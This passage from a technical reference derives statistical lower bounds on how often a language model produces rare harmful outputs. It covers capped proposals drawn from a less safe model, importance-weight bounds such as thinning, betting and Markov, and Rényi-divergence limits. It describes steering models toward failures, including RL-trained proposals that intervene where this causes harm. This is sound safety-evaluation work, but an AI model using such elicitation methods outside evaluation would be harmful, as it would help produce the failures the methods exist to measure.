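The following proof, made for this reference, covers both ways of charging the budget and any choice of caps in step 1. Let R be the likelihood ratio of the text so far. At the start R is 1 and b is c, so R·b = c. Each new token multiplies R by its realised ratio, which is at most a. Dividing b by a therefore cannot increase R·b, and dividing b by the realised ratio leaves R·b unchanged. Since the realised ratio is at most a, and a is at most b, the budget never falls below 1. When the output ends,

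R ≤ c/b ≤ c.

This is true of every output the proposal could generate, so μ ≥ q(F)/c as before. The bound still holds if some of the budget is left at the end.

The proof requires the evaluator to check the budget before sampling each token. The comment suggests switching to the target once the product of the caps exceeds the output's limit, c, but with a = 2 the product could by then be almost 2c. Limiting a to the remaining budget avoids this.

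The caps also need to hold for text the evaluator never sees. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which sets a similar divergence budget for training a coding model, warns that checking every observed token only diagnoses that one run. The guarantee needs the budget to hold on practically every run the model could produce.

Because the cap can depend on the text so far, the choice of where to use the budget can be automated. The comment proposes training the less safe model by reinforcement learning with an extra output that sets a at each token. The model would then learn to intervene only where this helps cause a failure. A simpler option is a fixed schedule, such as putting the budget on the first few tokens, which often determine whether a model refuses.

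### Charging the realised ratio

Dividing the budget by the realised ratio instead of the full cap makes it last much longer. Suppose the four-token example recurred at every step, with c = 1,000 and a = 2. Dividing by the full cap each time would use up the budget after ten tokens. With the realised ratio, token 1 increases the remaining budget by 12.5%, because its probability is 0.80 under the proposal and 0.90 under the target. Each of the other three tokens halves the budget, but the proposal picks them only 20% of the time. On average, the log of the budget falls by 0.044 nats per token from its starting value of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so the budget lasts for about 150 tokens.

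This helps most when the evaluator does not know where a failure will begin. Suppose a fatal token can appear at any of 100 positions, with probability 10⁻⁸ at each, and that u resembles the target except that it makes this token much more likely. The failure probability μ is again about 10⁻⁶. If each position uses its full cap, the evaluator can apply the factor of 1,000 at one position, which raises q(F) only to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Realised accounting allows the full factor at every position, because every other token has a ratio just below 1 and so uses none of the budget before the fatal token appears. The proposal then fails with probability close to 10⁻³, almost the maximum that the cap allows.

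He and colleagues' max-divergence version of the budget lies between the two. At each step, it deducts the largest ratio that any token had, which may be less than the permitted cap, and carries the unused budget forward. They describe an earlier method, CP-Fuse, that does account for the realised ratio of the text so far, but it is designed to balance two models and does not enforce a limit chosen by the user.

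A fixed budget allows few large interventions, however the evaluator applies it. Vijayavallabh proves that if the KL divergence of a complete output is at most K, the expected number of tokens with a divergence above ε is at most K/ε. A cap of 1,000 limits K to 6.9 nats, so on average at most seven tokens can diverge from the target by more than 1 nat. A less safe model that also tends to produce different greetings or a different layout will use up the budget on those differences. The best u therefore differs from the target mainly where failures begin.

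### Capping complete outputs

A cap can also apply to a finished output, as in best-of-N, where the cap is N however long the output is. If the evaluator instead chooses repeatedly during generation, the cap grows with the output's length. Vijayavallabh shows that choosing among n continuations for each of B successive blocks of text gives a cap of nᴮ. With 64 continuations for each ten-token block, a 200-token output has a cap of 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶.

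Vijayavallabh also compared the two approaches at the same total cap of 64, although the aim was better answers rather than more failures. Choosing the best of 64 complete drafts raised the score from a language-model judge by 0.10, on a scale where 0.5 means parity with a fixed opponent. Spreading the same cap across the tokens raised it by 0.02. One likely reason is that a per-token rule can use only the text so far, while a choice among drafts can use how each one ends. In a separate comparison, however, choosing among 64 drafts took 21.8 times as much computation as generating one output under a per-token cap. An evaluator who can predict where failures begin has more to gain from the per-token method than this experiment suggests.

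Prinster and colleagues cap complete outputs by accept-reject sampling. A version for likely failures would draw an output y from u and keep it with probability min(1, β·p(y)/u(y)), so that outputs with too high a ratio usually drop out. If the evaluator repeats this until an output survives, the cap can be as high as β/ψ, where ψ is the chance of keeping any one draw. A small change, derived for this reference, avoids having to know ψ. After a rejection, the evaluator takes a fresh output from the target model. The proposal is then

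q(y) = min(u(y), β·p(y)) + (1 − ψ)·p(y) ≤ (β + 1)·p(y),

so β = 999 gives a cap of 1,000.

In the example with "Sure", suppose u starts that way 60% of the time and afterwards writes exactly like the target. Its failures have a likelihood ratio of 600,000, so the evaluator keeps about one in 600, and q(F) is again about 10⁻³. If u also words the rest of the answer differently, so that its typical outputs become another 10,000 times as likely under u as under the target, the evaluator keeps only one ten-thousandth as many of them, which removes nearly all the gain. A per-token budget loses less of the gain to such differences, because the proposal moves back towards the target's wording as the budget shrinks.

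### Mixing at every token or once per output

Mixing some of the target model into the proposal limits the importance weights, but for a long output it matters how the evaluator mixes. If the evaluator mixes the two sets of probabilities at every token,

q(v) = ε·p(v) + (1 − ε)·u(v),

then each token contributes a factor of at most 1/ε to the weight, and an output of T tokens can have a weight of up to (1/ε)ᵀ. If the evaluator instead makes one random choice per output, and lets either the target or u write the whole text, the weight of any output is at most 1/ε.

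The two ways of mixing give very different weights even when the models disagree only moderately. Suppose u gives each token of a 100-token output half the probability that the target does, and ε = 0.1. Mixing at every token makes each token 0.55 times as likely as under the target, so the output's weight is about 10²⁶. If one model is chosen for the whole output, the weight is just under 10.

To get this benefit, the evaluator has to compute q(y) as ε·p(y) + (1 − ε)·u(y) for the complete output, whichever model wrote it. Using only that model's probability would give the wrong weight. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing in a small share of the safe policy for a related reason. The new policy can then take every action that the safe one can, so no ratio has a zero in the denominator.

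An evaluator who also wants to cap q(y)/p(y) could choose once per output whether to sample from the target, with probability ε, or from a capped proposal. If the capped proposal has cap c, the resulting mixture caps q(y)/p(y) at ε + (1 − ε)·c and the weight p(y)/q(y) at 1/ε.

### Temperature, filters and rounding

All these guarantees are about p, so p must be the distribution the deployed model actually samples from. Vijayavallabh makes this point about copyright protection, where the certificate holds only relative to the safe model as sampled. Small mismatches at each token multiply over a long output, just as the caps do.

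Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the target gives some other token a probability near 1, a token with probability 10⁻⁶ at temperature 1 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at temperature 0.7. A bound measured at temperature 1 may therefore be hundreds of times too high for a product that runs at 0.7.

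The wrong temperature also distorts the probabilities of ordinary text. Suppose two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, the more likely one has probability 0.958. If the evaluator records 0.9 for a hundred such tokens in a row, the recorded probability of the text is too low by a factor of about 540.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the others to zero and rescales. If the evaluator applies this filter to the target first, the capping rule excludes the removed tokens, since a times zero is zero. Filtering after capping can push a token over its cap. In the four-token example, keeping only the top two tokens of the proposal leaves 0.80 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.816 and 0.184. If the target runs without a filter, the second token is now 2.04 times as likely under the proposal as under the target, although its cap is 2. A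 2% excess at each of 100 tokens would raise the cap for the output by a factor of about 7.5. He et al. avoid this by solving for their combined distribution only after applying temperature and the repetition penalty, a setting that discourages repeated words, and then sampling from the result directly.

Even with identical settings, two inference engines (the programs that run the model) can give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers and order their additions differently. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Rounding a logit in this range can shift it by up to 0.0625, which changes the token's probability by roughly 6%. If 100 such errors all went in the same direction, they would change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 300. He and colleagues run their models in bfloat16 but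 do the calculation that enforces the limit in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes that calculation more precise but doesn't undo the models' rounding.

An evaluator can allow for these errors in the cap. Suppose the logarithm of each token's probability differs by at most η between the evaluator's copy of the target and the deployed model. By a derivation made for this reference, a proposal with cap c relative to the evaluator's copy has a cap of

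c·exp(η·T)

relative to the deployed model. With η = 0.01, the allowance is a factor of 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. Independent errors that average out to zero would typically add up to much less, around 0.3 in the logarithm for 1,000 tokens, but the cap has to cover the worst case. *Train What You Deploy* suggests a schedule that reserves more of the budget for positions with larger numerical uncertainty, as long as the developer fixes it in advance.

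If the deployed engine can report token probabilities, the evaluator can also use it to rescore the sampled outputs. These scores give an estimate of the excess e over the cap, and the weaker bound (q(F) − e)/c still applies. When large errors are rare, this loosens the bound less than the worst-case allowance does, but estimating e from samples adds sampling error to the bound.

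## From samples to a bound with a stated confidence

Importance sampling can greatly overestimate μ, so a lower confidence bound has to limit how often an overestimate puts the bound above μ. Nazeri and colleagues point out that earlier work on rare language-model outputs, including Angell and colleagues', reported estimates without such a guarantee.

In the worked example, the cap c was 1,000 and 50 of 1,000 outputs from the proposal failed. Suppose the evaluator also computes importance weights, and every observed failure has a weight of 0.01. The proposal then makes these outputs 100 times as likely, well within the cap. The estimate of μ is 50 × 0.01/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Several methods turn the same data into a lower bound with 95% confidence or slightly more.

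| Method | What it requires | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson limit divided by c | A cap that holds for every output | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Markov's inequality | Exact weights | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half the minimum of five estimates | Exact weights, five separate groups of samples | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Thinning | Exact weights, a ceiling C | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Empirical Bernstein | Exact weights, a ceiling C | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
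| Betting | Exact weights, a stake | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The cap bound is the only one that doesn't use the weights. It counts each failure at the smallest weight the cap allows, 0.001, which is a tenth of the actual weight here.

### Markov's inequality and the minimum of several estimates

Markov's inequality applies to any random quantity that is never negative. The chance that such a quantity reaches k times its mean is at most 1/k, since otherwise the large values alone would give a higher mean. The estimate μ̂ has mean μ, or less if the proposal misses some failures. Setting k = 1/δ gives

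μ ≥ δ·μ̂, with confidence 1 − δ.

In the worked example, the Markov bound is 0.05 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound requires only that the evaluator fix the proposal in advance, and it holds even if the weights are uncapped and unbounded. If B appears in the earlier example, the estimate jumps to 0.5 and the Markov bound is 0.025, which is far too high. This happens in only one experiment in a million, and the guarantee allows errors in one in 20.

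More samples barely help. Even when μ̂ has settled at μ, the bound is only μ/20 at 95% confidence and μ/100 at 99%.

Splitting the samples into groups reduces this loss. By Markov's inequality, half of each group's estimate exceeds μ with probability at most 1/2. Half of the smallest of m independent estimates exceeds μ only if half of every estimate does, which has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. Half of the smallest estimate is therefore a lower bound on μ with confidence 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, or 96.9% with five groups. In the worked example, each group has 200 outputs and about ten failures. If the smallest count is six, the smallest estimate is 6 × 0.01/200 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

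Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007), in *From Sampling to Model Counting*, used this argument to count the solutions of logical formulas. Their program fixes some variables at random, counts the remaining solutions exactly, and doubles the count for each variable it fixed. The result is correct on average but varies enormously between runs, so they report a scaled-down minimum of several runs. They showed with 99% confidence that one circuit-design formula with nearly 9,000 variables has at least 10¹³³⁹ solutions. Exact counting programs had found none in 12 hours. A sampler guides the choice of variables, and a bad sampler, like a bad proposal, weakens the bound but never invalidates it.

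Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012) applied the method to importance sampling in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*. They note that the minimum tends to fall as the number of groups grows, but each group then needs a smaller correction. At 95% confidence, the minimum is divided by the m-th root of 20, where m is the number of groups. This divisor is 20 for one group, 1.8 for five and 1.16 for 20. But with 20 groups of 50 outputs, the worked example has an 80% chance that at least one group contains no failure, which makes the bound zero.

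Gogate and colleagues also derive a bound from the largest single weight. By our calculation, this bound can exceed the plain Markov bound by at most 3% at 95% confidence, because the largest weight cannot exceed the sum of all the weights. In the worked example, the bound is only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Truncating weights and thinning failures

The Clopper–Pearson limit loses much less than Markov's inequality, but it applies only to counts. The evaluator can turn weighted failures into a count by discarding some of them at random. The procedure has four steps:

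1. Before sampling, choose a ceiling C. Treat any weight above C as equal to C.
2. Draw n outputs from the proposal, and keep each failure with probability min(w, C)/C.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit L from the number of failures kept out of n.
4. Report C·L as the lower bound on μ.

The ceiling plays the part of the threshold T in the earlier table of capping operations.

The proof that this bound is valid was made for this reference. Let r be the probability that one draw from the proposal is a failure and survives the thinning. Summing over the outputs in F,

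r = Σ q(y)·min(w(y), C)/C = (1/C)·Σ min(p(y), C·q(y)) ≤ μ/C.

The draws are independent, so the number kept has a binomial distribution with success probability r. The Clopper–Pearson limit L is therefore at most r with confidence 1 − δ, and whenever it is,

μ ≥ C·r ≥ C·L.

In the worked example with C = 0.01, every failure has the full weight C, so the evaluator keeps all 50. The limit is 0.039 as before, and the bound is 0.01 × 0.039 = 3.9 × 10⁻⁴.

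Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, use the same device to sharpen Markov's inequality. They compare a non-negative quantity with a threshold multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The probability that the quantity is larger equals the average of the quantity capped at the threshold, divided by the threshold. Markov's bound on this probability is therefore exact if the quantity never exceeds the threshold.

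The cap bound is a special case of thinning. Under a cap of c, every output from the proposal has a weight of at least 1/c. If the evaluator sets C = 1/c, every failure survives with probability 1, so the bound is L/c and the evaluator does not need to compute the weights.

If a few outputs have likelihood ratios above the cap c, thinning at C = 1/c corrects for them, because their weights are below C and the evaluator keeps fewer of them. The quantity C·r then equals (q(F) − e)/c, where e is only the excess that falls on failures. An evaluator who rescores outputs on the deployed engine can therefore use thinning instead of estimating e separately, and L already allows for the sampling error.

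A ceiling that is too low wastes weight, and one that is too high leaves few failures to count.

| Ceiling C | Failures kept, out of 50 | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (equal to 1/c) | 50 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | about 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | most likely 0 | 0 |

Statisticians have long truncated weights, though mostly to improve estimates. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) recommends a ceiling that grows like the square root of the number of samples, which keeps both the truncation bias and the random error small. For 1,000 samples, this ceiling would cut the weight of B from 500 to about 32, and the resulting estimate from 0.5 to 0.03, but would leave weights of 0.01 unchanged. A good ceiling for a lower bound is much smaller, because it has to match the weights of the failures.

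Truncation is also common in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows how to bound the amount truncation removes. If the proposal covers all of the target's outputs, the untruncated weights have a mean of 1. If the truncated weights have a mean of 1 − g, truncation has removed g, so μ is at most g higher than the truncated mean. This also gives an upper bound on μ, but the bound is seldom useful for rare failures. In the worked example, a gap g of 1% would put the upper bound above 0.01, more than 20 times the estimate.

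### Empirical Bernstein and betting bounds

Thinning adds randomness of its own, so two evaluators with the same samples can report different bounds. It also discards information when many weights lie below C. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the truncated weights directly. Let Yᵢ be min(w(yᵢ), C) if output i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let Ȳ and V be the mean and sample variance of these values. With confidence 1 − δ,

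μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7C·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proved a more general version, in which each sample can have its own threshold. They tested it on 100,000 simulated runs of the mountain-car problem, a standard control task. The weighted scores averaged 0.191. The largest score in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 10⁹·⁴. Without truncation, the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703, and Hoeffding's inequality, which depends even more on the largest possible value, gave −5,831,000. Neither bound was useful, because the true value had to lie between 0 and 1. Truncation raised the empirical Bernstein bound to 0.154.

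In the worked example, the empirical Bernstein bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, lower than the bound from thinning. At 95% confidence, its last term lowers the bound by as much as losing 8.6 failures of weight C would, so the method does badly when failures are few. It does better when most outputs sampled from the proposal are failures and their weights are similar but below C. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are failures, half with weight 0.004 and half with 0.006, and C is 0.01. The estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻³. Thinning gives a bound of about 4.7 × 10⁻³, and empirical Bernstein gives 4.8 × 10⁻³.

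Betting does slightly better still, with 4.9 × 10⁻³, and needs no ceiling. To test whether μ could be as low as some value ν, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money. After each output, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ·(X − ν),

where X is the output's weight if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the output and keeps it below 1/ν, so wealth never becomes negative. If μ is at most ν, the game is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The evaluator therefore rules out every ν for which wealth has reached 1/δ, and reports the smallest ν that remains.

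With a stake of λ = 45 in the worked example, each failure multiplies wealth by about 1.43 and each non-failure multiplies it by about 0.984. Wealth reaches 20 for every ν up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is the lower bound. Stakes of 10 and 200 would have given bounds of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the stake affects the bound but need not be exact. The stake can also change during the experiment, as long as each choice depends only on earlier outputs.

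Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, develop betting bounds for importance-weighted data that do not require a known maximum weight. Their example is a medical trial that assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 within a small high-risk group. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000, so a method that depends on the maximum gives needlessly wide intervals. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) reports that betting intervals outperformed the alternatives on bounded data without importance weights, and that they adapted to low variance and asymmetry.

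### Choices made after seeing the data

The Clopper–Pearson, Markov and empirical Bernstein guarantees assume that the evaluator chooses the proposal, the ceiling and the number of samples in advance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 proposals, each with its own samples, and reports the highest bound. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high can be 64%. The evaluator can correct for this by using δ = 0.05/20 for each proposal. In the worked example, this lowers the cap bound only from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The evaluator can instead use the first samples only to choose a proposal, then compute the bound from new samples.

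Choosing the cap after the fact causes the same problem, because proposals with different caps are different proposals.

The evaluator also has to define the set of failures, F, before sampling. Long outputs are nearly always unique, so an evaluator who defined F afterwards could define it as exactly the 1,000 outputs in the sample. The observed failure rate would then be 100%, even if the probability of ever producing any of those outputs again were close to zero.

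An evaluator who tries many ceilings C on the same samples and reports the highest bound has many chances to be wrong. Ionides's rule picks the ceiling that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error from the data. This is reasonable for an estimate, but a bound computed on the same data is no longer guaranteed to hold with the stated confidence. Thomas and colleagues choose the ceiling on one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. In the worked example this would leave 950 outputs. If 47 of them fail, thinning at C = 0.01 gives a bound of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the split lowers the bound very little. However, the 50 outputs set aside have about an 8% chance of containing no failure, and a proposal that fails less often would need a larger share set aside.

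Stopping early is a subtler form of reuse. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe an analyst who computes an interval, finds it inconclusive, and collects more data. The final sample size then depends on the results, so an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid. If an evaluator recomputed a 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit after every output and never stopped sampling, the limit would eventually exceed q(F) with probability 1. An evaluator who plans five looks at the data can divide δ by five, but one who wants to be able to stop at any time needs an always-valid bound, which holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

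A betting bound remains valid if the evaluator stops as soon as the result is convincing, because Ville's inequality covers the whole history of the gambler's wealth. This flexibility makes the bound slightly weaker. In the worked example it is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth below the thinning bound. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also prove that the proposal can change between samples in response to earlier results, provided each output's weight uses the proposal that generated it. An evaluator can keep improving the proposal without discarding any data.

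The Markov bound is also always valid, provided the proposal stays the same. Ramdas and Manole show that the running average of such samples has at most a δ chance of ever reaching μ/δ, so the evaluator can use δ times the highest running average so far as the lower bound on μ. If the first failure in the worked example were the seventh output, the running average at that point would be 0.01/7, and the bound would be 7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. For truncated weights, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives an always-valid form of the empirical Bernstein bound.

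### Normal intervals and self-normalised estimates

The normal interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) is inaccurate for rare failures even under plain sampling. Importance weights can make it worse, because a sample that misses rare outputs with very large weights greatly understates the variance.

In the example with A and B, nearly every experiment finds only A. The weights are then all equal, and the 95% interval runs from about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, which misses the true value of 10⁻⁶. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) warn more generally that the sample variance can look reliable when the sampler has not yet reached the most probable failures. Yang and colleagues built a toy case in which most batches missed one side of the failure region, and the measured spread of the weights was far too small.

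Checking the variance therefore does not show whether the sample is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that however badly the proposal fits, a test based on the estimated variance is likely to indicate convergence by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. For similar reasons, *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) rejects Student-t intervals in favor of a bound based on Rényi divergence.

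*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge as failures become rarer. In the notation used here, the weight of a failure drawn from the target model must become negligible compared with n·μ, with probability approaching 1. Half of the target's failures in the example are of type B and have weight 500, so n must be much larger than 500/10⁻⁶, or 500 million. An evaluator cannot check this condition from the proposal's samples if those samples include no type B failures.

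Underestimates of this kind leave a lower bound valid, and the lower end of the normal interval is usually conservative when a few weights are very large, but its stated confidence is not guaranteed. Suppose the proposal fails on 99% of outputs, always with weight 0.01, so that μ is 0.0099. In 37% of experiments with 100 samples, every output fails. The standard error is then zero, and the lower limit is 0.01, which is above μ. The difference is small here, but the evaluator expected the limit to exceed μ in at most 5% of experiments. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) recommends one-sided inequalities for importance-weighted estimates because their errors in the two directions behave very differently.

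Self-normalised estimates pose a greater risk of overstating μ. They divide the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all sampled outputs, instead of by n:

Σ w(yᵢ)·1[yᵢ ∈ F] / Σ w(yᵢ).

Statisticians use this form when they know the probabilities only up to a constant factor, and sometimes to reduce noise. But the ratio can be far too high on average. Suppose the 950 harmless outputs in the worked example also have weight 0.01, because the proposal almost never produces the plain refusals that make up 99% of the target's outputs. The self-normalised estimate is then 0.5/10 = 0.05, which is 100 times the ordinary estimate. If μ is really 5 × 10⁻⁴, multiplying by δ = 0.05 gives a supposed lower bound of 2.5 × 10⁻³, five times too high. Markov's inequality does not justify this bound, because it requires an estimate whose mean is at most μ.

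*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a valid lower bound for self-normalised estimates. This requires a special inequality for the random fluctuations and a separate correction for the bias. An evaluator who can read both models' token probabilities can compute exact weights and does not need to normalise them.

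## What Rényi divergence adds to a limit on the largest ratio

The cap c depends only on the output whose probability the proposal raises by the largest factor. If a proposal makes one obscure output a billion times as likely, c is at least a billion, even if every other likelihood ratio is below 10. Rényi divergence averages the ratios, and a parameter α, called the order, sets how much the largest ones count. Every order above 1 gives a lower bound on μ, and for some proposals this bound is much higher than q(F)/c. KL divergence, the usual measure in machine learning, has order 1 and gives an extremely weak bound when the proposal seldom fails.

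### Definition and special orders

For α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence of q from p is

D_α(q‖p) = (1/(α − 1))·ln Σ q(y)·(q(y)/p(y))^(α−1), summed over all outputs y.

The sum is the average of the ratio q(y)/p(y), raised to the power α − 1, over outputs drawn from the proposal. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 undoes the power, so exp(D_α) is a kind of average likelihood ratio. At α = 2 it is the ordinary mean. As α falls to 1 it approaches the geometric mean, and D₁ is the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity it approaches the largest ratio, so D_∞ is the max divergence, and a cap of c means D_∞(q‖p) ≤ ln c.

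*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), the standard reference on these properties, shows that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. It also shows that the divergence of order 2 is D₂ = ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (q(y) − p(y))²/p(y) is the chi-square divergence.

Take a model with three possible outputs.

| Output | Target p | Proposal q | q/p | p/q |
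|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.80 |
| Partial answer | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.05 |

The mean of q/p under the proposal is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.28, so D₂(q‖p) is ln 5.28 = 1.66 and χ² is 4.28. Swapping p and q gives different numbers, because Rényi divergence is not symmetric at these orders.

| Order | D(q‖p) | exp of it | D(p‖q) | exp of it |
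|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.67 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 5.28 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| ∞ (max) | 3.00 | 20 | 0.59 | 1.80 |

Rényi divergence is the same at every order only when every output the proposal can produce has the same likelihood ratio. The ideal proposal, which is the target restricted to its failures, has this property, so its divergence is ln(1/μ) at every order. Van Erven and Harremoës note that the divergence is the same at every order for any distribution restricted to an event.

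### A lower bound from any order above 1

The derivation uses Hölder's inequality. For non-negative numbers x and z, and for β = α/(α − 1),

Σ x·z ≤ (Σ x^α)^(1/α) · (Σ z^β)^(1/β).

Sum over the outputs in F, with x = q(y)/p(y)^(1/β) and z = p(y)^(1/β). The product x·z is q(y), so the left side is q(F). The last sum on the right is Σ p(y) = μ. The other sum has the terms q(y)·(q(y)/p(y))^(α−1), which also appear in the definition of D_α. Extending it from F to all outputs can only increase it, and it then equals exp((α − 1)·D_α(q‖p)). Therefore

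q(F) ≤ (exp(D_α(q‖p))·μ)^((α−1)/α),

and solving for μ gives

μ ≥ q(F)^(α/(α−1)) · exp(−D_α(q‖p)).

At infinite order, the exponent α/(α − 1) becomes 1 and exp(D_∞) is the largest ratio, so the bound reduces to μ ≥ q(F)/c. At order 2, the bound is q(F)² divided by the mean ratio.

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives the same proof and applies the inequality to the privacy of people whose records are in a database. Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a published result can change when one person's record changes. In its strict form, the max divergence is at most ε, so no bad outcome can become more than exp(ε) times as likely. Mironov's version limits the Rényi divergence of a finite order instead, and the guarantee then depends on how likely the outcome already was. With order 10 and a limit of 0.1, an outcome of probability 0.5 stays between 0.419 and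 0.586, but one of probability 10⁻⁶ can fall to 0.195 × 10⁻⁶ or rise to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶. The strict form with the same limit would allow a change of only about 10% in either case.

The exponent on q(F) causes this loss, even when the proposal and the target are identical. If failure has a 5% probability under both, the order-2 bound is 0.05², or 0.25%. Mironov also points out that the inequality is not tight for small divergences.

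### The KL case

As α falls to 1, the exponent α/(α − 1) grows without limit and the bound goes to zero. A KL limit therefore needs a separate argument, from the data-processing inequality: merging outputs into categories, or processing them in any other way, cannot increase a divergence. Suppose the evaluator keeps only the judge's verdict on each output. The proposal then produces "failure" with probability q(F) and the target with probability μ, so

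q(F)·ln(q(F)/μ) + (1 − q(F))·ln((1 − q(F))/(1 − μ)) ≤ D₁(q‖p).

Dropping the small positive term −(1 − q(F))·ln(1 − μ) from the left side and solving for μ gives

μ ≥ exp(−(D₁(q‖p) + h)/q(F)),

where h = −q(F)·ln q(F) − (1 − q(F))·ln(1 − q(F)) is the entropy of the verdict, never more than 0.69. The bound divides the divergence by q(F) before taking the exponential, so a proposal that fails on 5% of outputs multiplies the divergence by 20.

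The bounds for the three-output model depend on which outputs count as failures. The KL column lists exact solutions to the inequality for the verdicts.

| Failures | True μ | q(F) | Infinite order | Order 2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.0076 | 0.0030 |
| Harmful and partial answers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.071 |

The infinite-order bound is exact for harmful answers because they have the largest ratio. It is loosest when partial answers also count, because it divides their probability by 20 although their ratio is only 3.33. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, therefore choose whichever order gives the tightest bound, and call the infinite-order version "much cruder". An evaluator can do the same without lowering the confidence level, because all these bounds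 increase with q(F), so a single lower confidence limit on q(F) makes them all valid at once.

### The same limit at different orders

Now suppose the evaluator knows only that the divergence at one order is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

| Order with a limit of ln 1,000 | Bound if q(F) = 1 | Bound if q(F) = 0.5 | Bound if q(F) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
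| 2 | 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.1 | 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 (KL) | 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶² |

A proposal can attain the last entry, so the entry does not reflect a flaw in the proof. Suppose the proposal produces one of the target's failures with probability 0.05, and otherwise one of its successes. Its KL divergence is about 0.05·ln(0.05/μ), slightly less after counting the successes. Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, making the failures ten times rarer under the target increases each failure's ratio tenfold but adds only 0.05 × 2.3 = 0.12 nats. A limit of 6.9 nats therefore allows a ratio of about 10⁶⁰.

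*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calculates how much probability a changed policy can move onto a rare action under a fixed limit. If the action's original probability is μ, its maximum new probability shrinks only roughly as 1/ln(1/μ) under a KL limit, and as √μ under a chi-square limit. Under a cap c on the likelihood ratio, the maximum is c·μ. For a failure with μ = 10⁻¹² and a limit of ln 1,000 (c = 1,000), we calculate that the failure probability can be at most 10⁻⁹ under a capped proposal, 3 × 10⁻⁵ under one with an order-2 limit, and 27% under one with a KL limit.

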